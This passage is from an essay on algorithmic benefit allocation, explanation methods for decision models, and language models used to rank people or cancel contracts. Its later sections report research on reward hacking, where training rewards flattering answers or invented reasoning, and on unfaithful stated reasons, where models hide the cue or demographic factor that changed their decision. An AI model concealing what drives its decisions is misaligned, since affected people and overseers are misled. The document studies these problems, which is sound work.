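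Nebraska has published much more about its results than Arkansas did. The Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026) covers 4,570 people the state had reassessed by May 2026. Fifty-three per cent stayed in the same tier, 24 per cent moved up and 17 per cent moved down. The department concludes that the new tool's outcomes do not differ materially from the old one's.

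This compares one tool with another, and both could be wrong about the same people. To find out whether the funding meets people's needs, the state would have to look at what happens to them after they receive it. The department has a fair explanation for some of the cuts. Under the old system, it reassessed people mainly when someone asked, and families had no reason to ask when a person's needs had fallen.

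Families say that the assessments contain serious mistakes. Doug Straub, who is 45, cannot speak, walk or control his movements. His assessor marked behaviours such as wandering and verbal abuse as "not present", which is accurate but misleading because he is physically unable to do either. It was similarly misleading to say that the Arkansas amputee had no foot problems. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that the state had closed 107 appeals by the end of January 2026, including Straub's, without reversing any decision. The lack of reversals overstates how hard it was to get a correction, because 46 of the appeals ended in withdrawal or dismissal, some of them after officials had adjusted the assessment.

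Curt Safranek listed 49 problems with his son Will's assessment. Officials changed several answers, but the index stayed at 1.23, which is 0.01 short of the next tier. In September 2026 two other parents, both mental health professionals, told a state committee that officials had made typing errors when copying the index. In their example, one person would receive nearly $68,000 too much and another would lose the same amount (Bamer, 2026, *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled*). The department said it would review their concerns.

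Safranek also asked for emails about a consulting firm that the department had planned to hire to evaluate the system. The department estimated that providing them would cost $976,263.77 and take until 29 September 2076. After he narrowed the request to nine months of emails, the estimate fell to $474,383.02 and the date moved to 2051. For a family, waiting 25 years for records is no better than being refused them as a trade secret. *Nebraska Disability Advocate Sues DHHS Over Public Records Delays* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Safranek sued in October 2026.

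### The argument that opacity prolongs harm

These cases support a general argument about opacity and bad objectives:

1. Every practical objective leaves out something that people care about.
2. People usually discover which omissions matter by comparing the decisions with the aim.
3. Opacity delays that comparison.
4. Until someone finds and corrects a harmful omission, it goes on doing damage and reaches more people.
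5. Opacity therefore makes the harm last longer and spread further.

The claim about omissions is easy to accept, although many omissions are harmless. People can also find an omission before there are any decisions to compare. The patient group did so when it objected to the five-year cap in the UK liver score, but it could object only because it knew about the cap.

In Arkansas, opacity kept people from finding the cause of the harm, though not from noticing it. Dobbs knew what she had lost before the assessor left her home. But without knowing the cause, people could not show that the cuts were a mistake. Something similar happened to the family of a Nebraska lawmaker whose 37-year-old son lost his day services. According to The Reader's *DHHS error in case of Nebraskan with disabilities hits home with lawmaker* (2026), his parents were working out how to pay for the services themselves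 when an official called to say that there had been a "data entry error".

The harm from a delay can grow faster than the delay itself. Suppose a state reassesses 8,000 people at an even rate over a year, and a fault in its formula wrongly takes 10 hours a week from 5 per cent of them.

| Months until the state corrects the fault | People wrongly cut | Hours of care lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 6,500 |
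| 6 | 200 | 26,000 |
| 12 | 400 | 104,000 |
| 24 | 400 | 312,000 |

During the first year, doubling the delay quadruples the loss, because twice as many people go without care for twice as long on average. After that, the number of people affected stops rising, but each keeps losing hours of care.

### Is a nurse any easier to audit?

Human decisions are opaque too. A nurse who allows one person 40 hours of care and another 30 may be unable to say exactly why, and nobody can test how her decision would have changed if one answer had been different. In June 2018, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid refused to let Arkansas drop its formula and go back to nurses' discretion, which the agency called "subjective", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

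The lawsuits show the advantage of a formula. Fries could check Jacobs's group because the nurse had recorded her answers and the rules were fixed. Once the vendor knew about the cerebral palsy error, it was possible to identify everyone it affected. Without a formula, a nurse who underestimated the needs of people with cerebral palsy might have done so for her whole career and left no evidence.

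This is a good reason to prefer a formula that people can inspect, but it does not excuse keeping one secret. Arkansas's formula could be audited, but nobody was auditing it. One wrong calculation was found only through a federal lawsuit in which the formula's designer testified. As with Robodebt, a single mistake could affect hundreds of people. They could once have argued with a nurse during her visit, but the nurses who delivered the formula's results had no power to change them.

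Fries thinks ordinary people do not need to understand the method. "My washing machine isn't simple," he told Lecher, and argued that a more complex formula can serve the public better. But the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean. Recipients could also see that their care was inadequate, but the state did not accept this as evidence that the formula was wrong. Fries had advised Arkansas to phase in the changes and let staff adjust the results, and he said the state ignored him.

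### Systems that continued after exposure

A harder objection is that some harmful systems continued after their faults became public. Robodebt continued while tribunal members were rejecting its method. In Arkansas, the miscalculation in Jacobs's case became known about ten months after the formula took effect, but the state used the formula for another two years. De Liban and his colleagues say they told the state more than 20 times that cutting care before an appeal was illegal. Idaho disclosed its formula early in a lawsuit that is now nearly 15 years old.

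Opacity explains only part of why these harms lasted so long, because an agency that knows about a fault may have reasons not to correct it. After the parents' presentation in Nebraska, a committee member asked whether the state could suspend cuts until an outside review was finished. Tony Green, the official in charge, refused because paying for the increases without making the cuts would strain the budget.

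In *Calculated Need*, Osman, Paul and Weil argue that states use eligibility algorithms to control how many people qualify, and that discussing the algorithms in terms of accuracy hides a political choice. They applied the rules of five jurisdictions to the assessment of a real person who had lost eligibility in Missouri. The person qualified in Nebraska and Mississippi but not in Missouri, New Jersey or Washington, DC. If officials set a threshold to limit spending, publishing it will not reveal a mistake for them to fix.

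Publication still gives people something to challenge. The Idaho injunction restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, and the Arkansas plaintiffs kept their hours while their case continued. Disclosure can also make a remedy cheaper. Nebraska could deal with the alleged typing errors without suspending every cut by checking its copy of the index against the original, recalculating the tiers of the people affected, and restoring funding to anyone who lost it because of a typo.

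## What explanation methods can show about an allocation

Publishing a formula helps people who can read it or who know someone who can. Many machine-learned models are too complicated to understand this way, so developers use separate methods to explain their output. Most of these methods produce post hoc explanations, which are made after the output by something other than the model. Such explanations have helped people find some kinds of fault, but a score can be explained correctly and still measure the wrong thing.

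### Three questions about a refusal

A woman who does not get a place might want to know why she got her score, how the model treats people in general, or why the agency chose to predict cost. Her record and the model are enough to explain her score, and running the model on many records shows how it behaves overall. Judging whether the agency should have predicted illness instead requires evidence from outside the model, such as nurses' assessments of a sample of patients.

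Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish justifying a model from giving a person the information needed to challenge one decision. Justification concerns the use of the model on everyone. It includes the choice of prediction target, such as using health costs as a stand-in for health needs. They argue that developers and agencies should carry the burden of proof because justifying a model takes statistical expertise.

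### The methods on a small example

In the opening section, five people applied for two places, and the programme ranked them by what their care had cost. A had the greatest need but came fourth. Suppose each hospital visit and each regular medicine cost one unit, so the score is visits plus medicines.

| Applicant | Need | Visits | Medicines | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
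| C | 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| *Average* | 6.2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

This formula is an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow from the inputs to the score. Short lists of rules, points systems and small decision trees are other examples. Anyone with the formula and A's record can see why she scored 4 without a separate explanation.

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs. A popular version, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. It starts from the average score and fills in the person's own details one at a time, in every possible order. With two inputs, the contribution of the first is

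*φ*₁ = ½[*v*(1) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*(1, 2) − *v*(2)]

where *v* is the average score when the inputs in brackets are fixed at the person's values and the others vary as they do among all the applicants. For A, *v*(∅) is 6. Fixing only her visits gives 1 + 2 = 3, fixing only her medicines gives 4 + 3 = 7, and fixing both gives her actual score of 4. The contributions are therefore

visits: ½[(3 − 6) + (4 − 7)] = −3

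medicines: ½[(7 − 6) + (4 − 3)] = +1

They add up to −2, the difference between A's score and the average. The order makes no difference here because the formula only adds. If the score were visits multiplied by medicines, A's visits would contribute −6 in one order and −9 in the other, and their Shapley value would be the average of the two, −7.5.

The attribution for A correctly shows that her few visits lowered her score. But it would be the same if her need were 2 instead of 9, because need is not an input. An official who read it might even feel reassured, because few hospital visits can suggest good health.

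A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would alter the result. C has the last available place with a score of 8, so A would need 9. She could reach that with five more visits, five more medicines, or three more visits and two more medicines, and the agency has to choose which of these to tell her. All of them would be absurd advice, because a very ill person would have to use more care to qualify for care.

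A tester can also make up cases and run them through the model, changing one detail at a time. Researchers used simulated patients in this way to find the cancer fault in the UK liver score. The method works even if the tester cannot see inside the model, but it can vary only the model's inputs. To discover that A's score misrepresents her need, someone would have to measure the need of real applicants.

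### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes how researchers in the mid-1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical formula. But another method, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

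The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent them home without the care that had lowered their risk. This was a target mismatch, because the models predicted deaths under the usual care, but hospitals needed to know the risk without admission.

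The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It too had learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

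Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a more accurate kind of readable model, which Amsterdam later used for Smart Check. This kind of model adds up a separate risk score for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, and staff can view each score as a graph. Trained on records from the 1990s study, which covered 14,199 patients, the model again rated asthma as lowering risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. The graph for heart rate also looked strange, which led the researchers to discover that nobody in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the records showed normal rates as zero.

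Correcting such a model takes a single edit. Suppose a patient's risk scores add up to −2.5, including −0.3 for asthma. The model converts a total *s* into a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*), or 7.6 per cent for this patient. Setting the asthma score to zero raises the probability to 10 per cent, and a doctor who thinks asthma increases the risk could enter +0.5, which gives 15 per cent. The right score has to come from medical knowledge, because the data contain few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment.

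The readable model was also slightly more accurate than the less readable ones tested alongside it, scoring 0.857 compared with 0.849 for the best of them. On a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the two kinds of model were practically equal in accuracy. But the readable model for that task had more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers explained it by looking at the six most important terms for each of three patients.

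In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unedited pneumonia model is correct for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, so the low score for asthma is useful. Whether the score is a fault depends on what the model is for.

Doctors could spot this mismatch because it produced a weight that contradicted what they knew. A model that predicts cost may have no weights that look wrong. In the five-applicant formula, every visit and every medicine raises the score, as most people would expect from a measure of need.

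### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that agencies should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. She uses the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but on data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about as accurate. The simpler model predicted an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

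A shorter form is also less likely to contain a mistake. If staff enter each item wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 items will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three items.

Rudin's other main argument is that a post hoc explanation may not be fully faithful, meaning that it may not accurately report what caused the output. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one person in ten. Even close agreement does not show that the two use the same inputs. Rudin says the news organisation ProPublica wrongly assumed this when it approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, then concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with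 age and criminal history.

Readable models are sometimes less accurate than opaque ones. The neural networks in the pneumonia study were much more accurate on one dataset, and the one-page decision tree for German jobseekers missed a few more long-term cases than the complex model. Rudin denies only that there is *necessarily* a trade-off, particularly for tables of meaningful facts, which most allocation systems use. For organisations that still want an opaque model, she suggests a weaker rule that would require them to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Buyers could then judge whether the difference in accuracy justified using the opaque model.

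Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong. The Shapley values for applicant A are exact, but they summarise how A's score differs from the average and do not reproduce the whole formula. Rudin would accept many such methods if people called them summaries of predictions. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) also acknowledges that such explanations only approximate how a model reaches its output.

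A readable model also does little good if nobody checks it, as happened with Arkansas's home-care formula. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) cites an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing mistakes.

Some agencies worry that applicants will game a model they can read. Rudin answers that if applicants can game a model, it usually relies on a poor measure, since people should have to become more creditworthy to raise a well-designed credit score. This answer fits the five-applicant formula, which rewards extra hospital visits. It is less convincing for a good measure of need, because people can exaggerate their symptoms even when the agency has chosen its questions well.

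### Why attribution methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had found that different methods gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement over the neural network was similar to or worse than disagreement over logistic regression.

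A group of researchers and data scientists were also shown conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

In some of these conflicts, both explanations are correct because they measure different things. LIME, another common method, fits a simple formula to the model's output for cases close to the person's own. For applicant A, it would give visits a weight of +1, because one more visit would raise her score by 1. SHAP gives visits −3, because she had three fewer than average. Of the 25 interviewees, 19 would have considered these opposite signs a disagreement. The SHAP figure also depends on the comparison group. If A is compared only with B and C, who got the places, her visits contribute −5.

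*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends checking that two methods explain the same output and make the same comparison before treating a difference between their results as a fault. *GRANITE* (2026) discusses two further causes of disagreement: inputs whose effects depend on each other, and inputs that are correlated. It divides people into groups within which these problems are small, so that the methods agree more closely.

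Changing the model can change the explanation even when the decision stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models that made identical predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of comparisons, the two models' SHAP rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. The rankings differed most between models of different types, such as decision trees and linear formulas. In one example, both models rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is previous convictions in one explanation and age in the other.

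Both attributions could be faithful, since the models combine the inputs differently. But if the agency could just as well have chosen the other model, the defendant should not treat the reason she receives as a fact about her own behaviour.

### How much one explanation reveals

People usually want an explanation to tell them something about other cases, such as what would happen if they applied again with a higher income. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) test whether explanations can do this in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions about other people that was still possible given the decision the person received.

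SHAP explanations are provably uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because a deep enough tree can contain a tiny exception for any individual. For any set of decisions about a finite group of other people, some tree would produce those decisions and still give this individual the same score and explanation. Receiving several explanations does not solve the problem. If a tree is known to have at most three levels, it has at most eight different outputs and little room for exceptions, so SHAP is informative.

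Ordinary counterfactual explanations have the same weakness. Most software searches for a close case with a different result, but doesn't guarantee that it has found the closest one. With that guarantee, the person would learn that every case closer to hers gets the same decision.

This standard is demanding because it counts only what a person can rule out with certainty. An explanation that makes some patterns much less likely could still be useful, and Günther and colleagues say that developers can use these methods to look for bugs. For the person affected, though, the result partly supports Rudin, because an explanation tells that person more if they also know that the model is simple.

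She also cannot judge an explanation by how sensible it looks. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* cites a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes a test of seven methods that highlight the parts of a chest X-ray a model relied on. All seven did significantly worse than radiologists.

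An agency that wants to mislead people could also build a model whose explanations always look harmless, and Günther and colleagues cite research on how to do this. It can also mislead them just by choosing which true explanations to give. For example, the care programme could tell applicant A that she would have got a place if she had been taking five more medicines, and never mention hospital visits. If it had mentioned them, she might have said how far she lives from a hospital.

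### What a person needs for a challenge

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that a counterintuitive explanation should rarely help someone overturn a decision, although lawyers and computer scientists have often hoped it would. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. Even if she is right to think this is a mistake, the explanation shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near her case. Most models are, and the decision about her may still be correct.

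They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal:

- **Equally good models disagree about her.** Suppose the lender trains 20 models in the same way, and 14 refuse her while 6 accept her. Whichever answer is right, at least 6 of the 20 are wrong, so a model chosen at random from them has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her.
- **The lender's information is incorrect.** She would need to see her record and find out what the model does with the corrected values.
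- **Facts outside the model change the picture.** A student accused of cheating could produce earlier drafts of the essay.

Huang and Grote reach a similar view of counterfactual explanations. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if it mentioned that ratio, whereas showing the applicant her record would reveal it immediately. Counterfactuals are better at exposing discrimination, for instance by showing that changing only an applicant's race would have got him an interview. But a model might reject someone only for a combination of characteristics, so a check for discrimination may have to test every combination of the suspect ones. There are seven combinations for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

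They propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows what to ask. This would cost money, and the limit is needed because the answers can reveal private data or the model itself. Lyons, Velloso and Miller add in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) that even a good explanation needs a procedure for challenging the decision and someone to review it.

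These remedies would do less for applicant A. Her record is correct, and 20 accurate models of cost would probably all refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately take the decision-maker's aim as given, which helps her in one respect. If the programme's stated aim is to serve the neediest, she can send a doctor's letter and argue that she should have a place under that aim. If she won, she would get the care, but the programme would still rank similar applicants by cost.

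To challenge the target itself, she would need to know what the score predicts, why the programme chose it, and how closely it matches measured need, both overall and for different groups of patients. An agency could publish this information once for everyone. Huang and Grote suggest model cards as one way to tell the public how reliable a model is. These short documents describe a model's performance and the value judgements behind it.

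### Faults that explanations have exposed

People have a reasonable record of finding faults through explanations when they know what a sensible answer would be. Doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous. In Arkansas, the formula's designer worked through Ethel Jacobs's assessment by hand and found a calculation error that had cut her care. Sarah Meredith used a web calculator to see how strongly her age affected her liver score.

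Rudin gives an example from medical imaging. Researchers noticed that their neural network was using the word "portable", printed on some X-rays to show the type of machine, instead of relying only on the patient's anatomy. Although Rudin criticizes post hoc explanations, she thinks that even one of these would have revealed the error, which is easy to recognize once revealed because a printed label is not a symptom.

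The care-management software was a harder case for explanation methods, because an accurate attribution would have shown past costs and diagnoses raising a patient's predicted cost, as the developers intended. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing patients' scores with their health, which did not require explaining any scores.

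## Language models that allocate and state their reasons

The care-management software gave each patient a score without reasons. A language model asked to rank the same patients could write a paragraph about each one, mentioning a diagnosis, a recent fall and a daughter who has moved away. The paragraph might read like a nurse's note, but it might not include what determined the patient's rank.

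### Where the objective comes from

An auditor cannot check a language model the way Obermeyer's team compared cost with illness, because the model has no single target variable. Its objective comes partly from training and partly from the instruction someone writes for it.

In one common training method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that developers also penalise the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, a restraint of the same form as the one Marklund and colleagues analysed. The predicted rating is itself a proxy that compresses many things people value into one number, so training can reward answers that are long, flattering or supported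 by invented reasoning.

The agency's instruction is the closest thing the model has to a stated objective, and the model's training determines whatever the instruction leaves open. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models ten pairs of households and asked which household in each pair should get transitional housing, a scarce form of long-term support, and which should go to an emergency shelter. The instruction mentioned need and available resources but did not specify which kind of household to favour.

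When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the household at higher risk, while the other seven models favoured the one at lower risk. Just by changing models, an agency could have switched from helping the worst-off to helping those likely to do well.

### The Veterans Affairs contract review

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, used a language model to help decide which contracts to cancel. An executive order had given the VA 30 days to review all its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer on the Trump administration's cost-cutting team (the Department of Government Efficiency), wrote the tool and finished a first version on his second day. ProPublica obtained the code and the model's instructions.

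The model first extracted details such as the contract's total value. It then decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. In both steps it read only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model the VA had already paid for.

The instructions told the model to mark contracts that did not directly support patient care, that covered work VA staff could easily do themselves, or that concerned diversity programmes. They also asked it to consider whether prices were reasonable, but gave no information about normal prices or about which services a hospital needs to treat patients.

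The model marked several contracts for internet service, describing one as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". This was true, but hospitals need the internet. Direct patient care was a poor proxy for usefulness to veterans, and the model applied it literally.

Other errors came from missing or misread information. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. It also marked a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely, after recording every detail as "not found", on the assumption that the contract covered administrative or support services.

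ProPublica found that the only clarifications the designers added in response to past errors addressed cases where the model had marked too few contracts. As in fraud systems that count only savings, the designers ignored cases where it had marked too many.

The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts, and the VA had cancelled about 600 when GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, published its report. Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655. These totals do not show how many cancellations the tool caused. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but said he knew other people would vet his list, and the VA said its employees reviewed each decision several times. Those reviews would have given less protection against errors if the reviewers readily deferred to the tool. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

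### State programmes in 2026

US states are bringing AI into programmes that serve far more people. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, Florida's lawmakers included a system for checking food-assistance eligibility in the state's 2027 budget. New Hampshire is using Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information for unemployment claims, and some states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility.

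The states have a practical reason for doing this. In 2027, Medicaid and food assistance will have stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks, which means more work for the same staff. The VA has a similar problem with disability claims. It receives more than 2 million a year and takes an average of 130 days to decide each one. In an email obtained by ProPublica, a VA official proposed using AI and other changes to raise the share of claims processed within 30 days from 3 to 30 per cent.

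A chatbot that only answers questions can still affect who gets help. If it wrongly tells someone that she is ineligible, she may never apply, and so have no refusal to appeal. Amanda Renteria, head of the non-profit Code for America, recommends trying such systems in small counties first and watching for sharp falls in the number of eligible people. This would reveal a large error, but wrongful refusals could go unnoticed if a similar number of wrongful approvals offset them.

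### Ranking households and patients

Pokharel and colleagues also tested how well language models rank real people for housing. They used vulnerability assessments that homelessness services in St. Louis had collected from 2021 to 2024. To keep the records confidential, they ran two small models, Llama and DeepSeek, on their own computers. Each model compared households two at a time, covering about 40 per cent of the possible pairs, and an algorithm turned the results into a ranking. The team then repeated the process.

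The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The official score is the VI-SPDAT, the housing questionnaire described in the opening section.

| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 325 | 698 | 561 |
| Llama, first run and second run | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first run and second run | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
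| Llama and official score (two runs) | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek and official score (two runs) | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Disagreement with the official score is not necessarily a fault, since the questionnaire's developer has told cities to phase it out. The instruction was also to choose which household to prioritise for transitional housing, not specifically to judge which was more vulnerable, so Llama's negative correlations could partly reflect a preference for households that seemed likely to do well.

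The disagreement between runs is harder to excuse, because each single adult took part in about 130 comparisons per run, which should have produced a fairly stable order if the model's judgements were at all consistent. Questions people left unanswered were among the strongest influences on several of the rankings.

The models were no better at predicting which households caseworkers had placed in intensive housing programmes. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing, the official score reached 0.69 for single adults, compared with about 0.62 for Llama and 0.52 for DeepSeek. For families and young people, no ranking scored above 0.57. Placements depend heavily on what is available that week, so even a good ranking would not predict them closely. However, *Discretionary Trees* (2023), a study of homelessness services before formal scoring took over, found that caseworkers were procedurally consistent,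 so their discretion is not simply random.

A model can also contradict itself within a single run. It might put household X ahead of Y, Y ahead of Z, and Z ahead of X. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure this with a coefficient that for long lists is approximately

*ζ* = 1 − 4*r*

where *r* is the share of all groups of three that form such a circle. If 5 per cent do, *ζ* is 0.8. Coin flips would make a quarter of them circular, and *ζ* would be about zero.

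They tested Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models on the St. Louis records and on emergency patients' records. Llama contradicted itself least on all four datasets. Qwen's rankings were the most stable from one run to the next, but it contradicted itself most on three of the four datasets. An agency that checked only one kind of consistency could therefore pick a model that does badly on the other. Passing both checks would not be enough either, because a model that ranked people alphabetically would pass them.

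All the models that ranked the St. Louis households had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of late 2026. The best current models may well be more consistent. But an agency that cannot send confidential records to an outside company may have to use a small model it can run itself.

### Testing whether stated reasons are faithful

The usual test of whether a stated reason is faithful, and so reports what actually caused the output, has four steps:

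1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue that should not matter, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the one the cue suggests.
4. Count how often the model's reasoning acknowledges the cue.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2023. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of cue. The cue changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 7,161 of them (69.7 per cent). Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

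These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same responses raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result, probably in part because his cues were more explicit.

Models acknowledged the cue in 79.4 per cent of cases when it came from a stolen answer key, 53.9 per cent when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5 per cent when it was a claim about the model's own previous answer. Case files are full of expert opinions and earlier assessments, so an allocation system would often encounter the kinds of cue that models acknowledged least.

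Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before giving a shorter answer. A keyword search found the cue in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, found no link between this gap and the length of the reasoning. An agency that sends applicants only the final answer may therefore be withholding the more informative text, even if unintentionally.

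Researchers can also test whether the reasons a model gives affected its output. *TRIAGE* (2026) presents a system that predicts medical risks and writes a rationale for each prediction. For 1,000 patients, the researchers erased measurements that the rationale cited and ran the prediction again. The more they erased, the less the new predictions agreed with the originals. Erasing the same number of measurements at random had almost no effect. This suggests that the cited measurements affected the predictions, but the test cannot rule out influences that the rationales omitted.

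### Hiring, lending and medical priority

Decisions about people leave more room for a plausible excuse than exam questions do, because exam questions have correct answers and a stolen answer key is an obvious cue. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. With a short prompt and an instruction to avoid bias, the models treated the candidates almost equally. Adding realistic details about the employer, or telling the model to accept only the top 10 per cent, produced differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

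The researchers then examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's race or gender had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. None of the model's reasoning mentioned race or gender.

This method finds only the influences that someone thinks to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, therefore had one language model read a sample of applications and suggest factors that might matter. For each factor, their software created pairs of applications that differed in that factor, then used them to test seven other models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The software flagged a factor as a hidden influence if it had a statistically significant effect and the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

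In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the relevant responses. When two versions of an application had the same finances, it could describe the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Gemma 3 27B favoured applications by 4.8 points when they suggested good English and by 4.4 points when they were written in a formal tone. To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour particular factors, and the software detected 85 per cent of these biases.

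Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors much more often than the other models. It mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. Sometimes it added that the factor was irrelevant. A factor can still affect the decision when a model mentions it, but a reviewer at least knows which factor to check.

A model's stated reasons may influence its decision and still conceal a bias. *Thought Branches* (2025) analysed sentences in a model's reasoning about job candidates, such as remarks that someone was overqualified. Across eight résumés, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the gap between Black women and white men. If a model calls one candidate overqualified but not another with the same record, the remark can affect the decision without revealing why the model applied it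 to only one of them. The sample was small, and the effect was statistically significant for only five of the résumés.

The direction of bias varies with the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate salaries. On average, the estimates were 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions than for the female ones. Part of this gap came from the wording, since the researchers described the men with words like "decisive" and the women with words like "empathetic". *Disparity Laundering* (2026) studied medical priority and found that all 20 combinations of model and team structure rated Black patients as more urgent than white patients with otherwise identical cases.

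Some apparent biases are only noise. A model may score the same application differently each time, and researchers often compare the difference between two runs with the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of several groups. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentFairBench* that with six groups, the gap will be about 2.25 times as large as the difference between two runs even if there is no bias. An earlier draft of their paper made this mistaken comparison.

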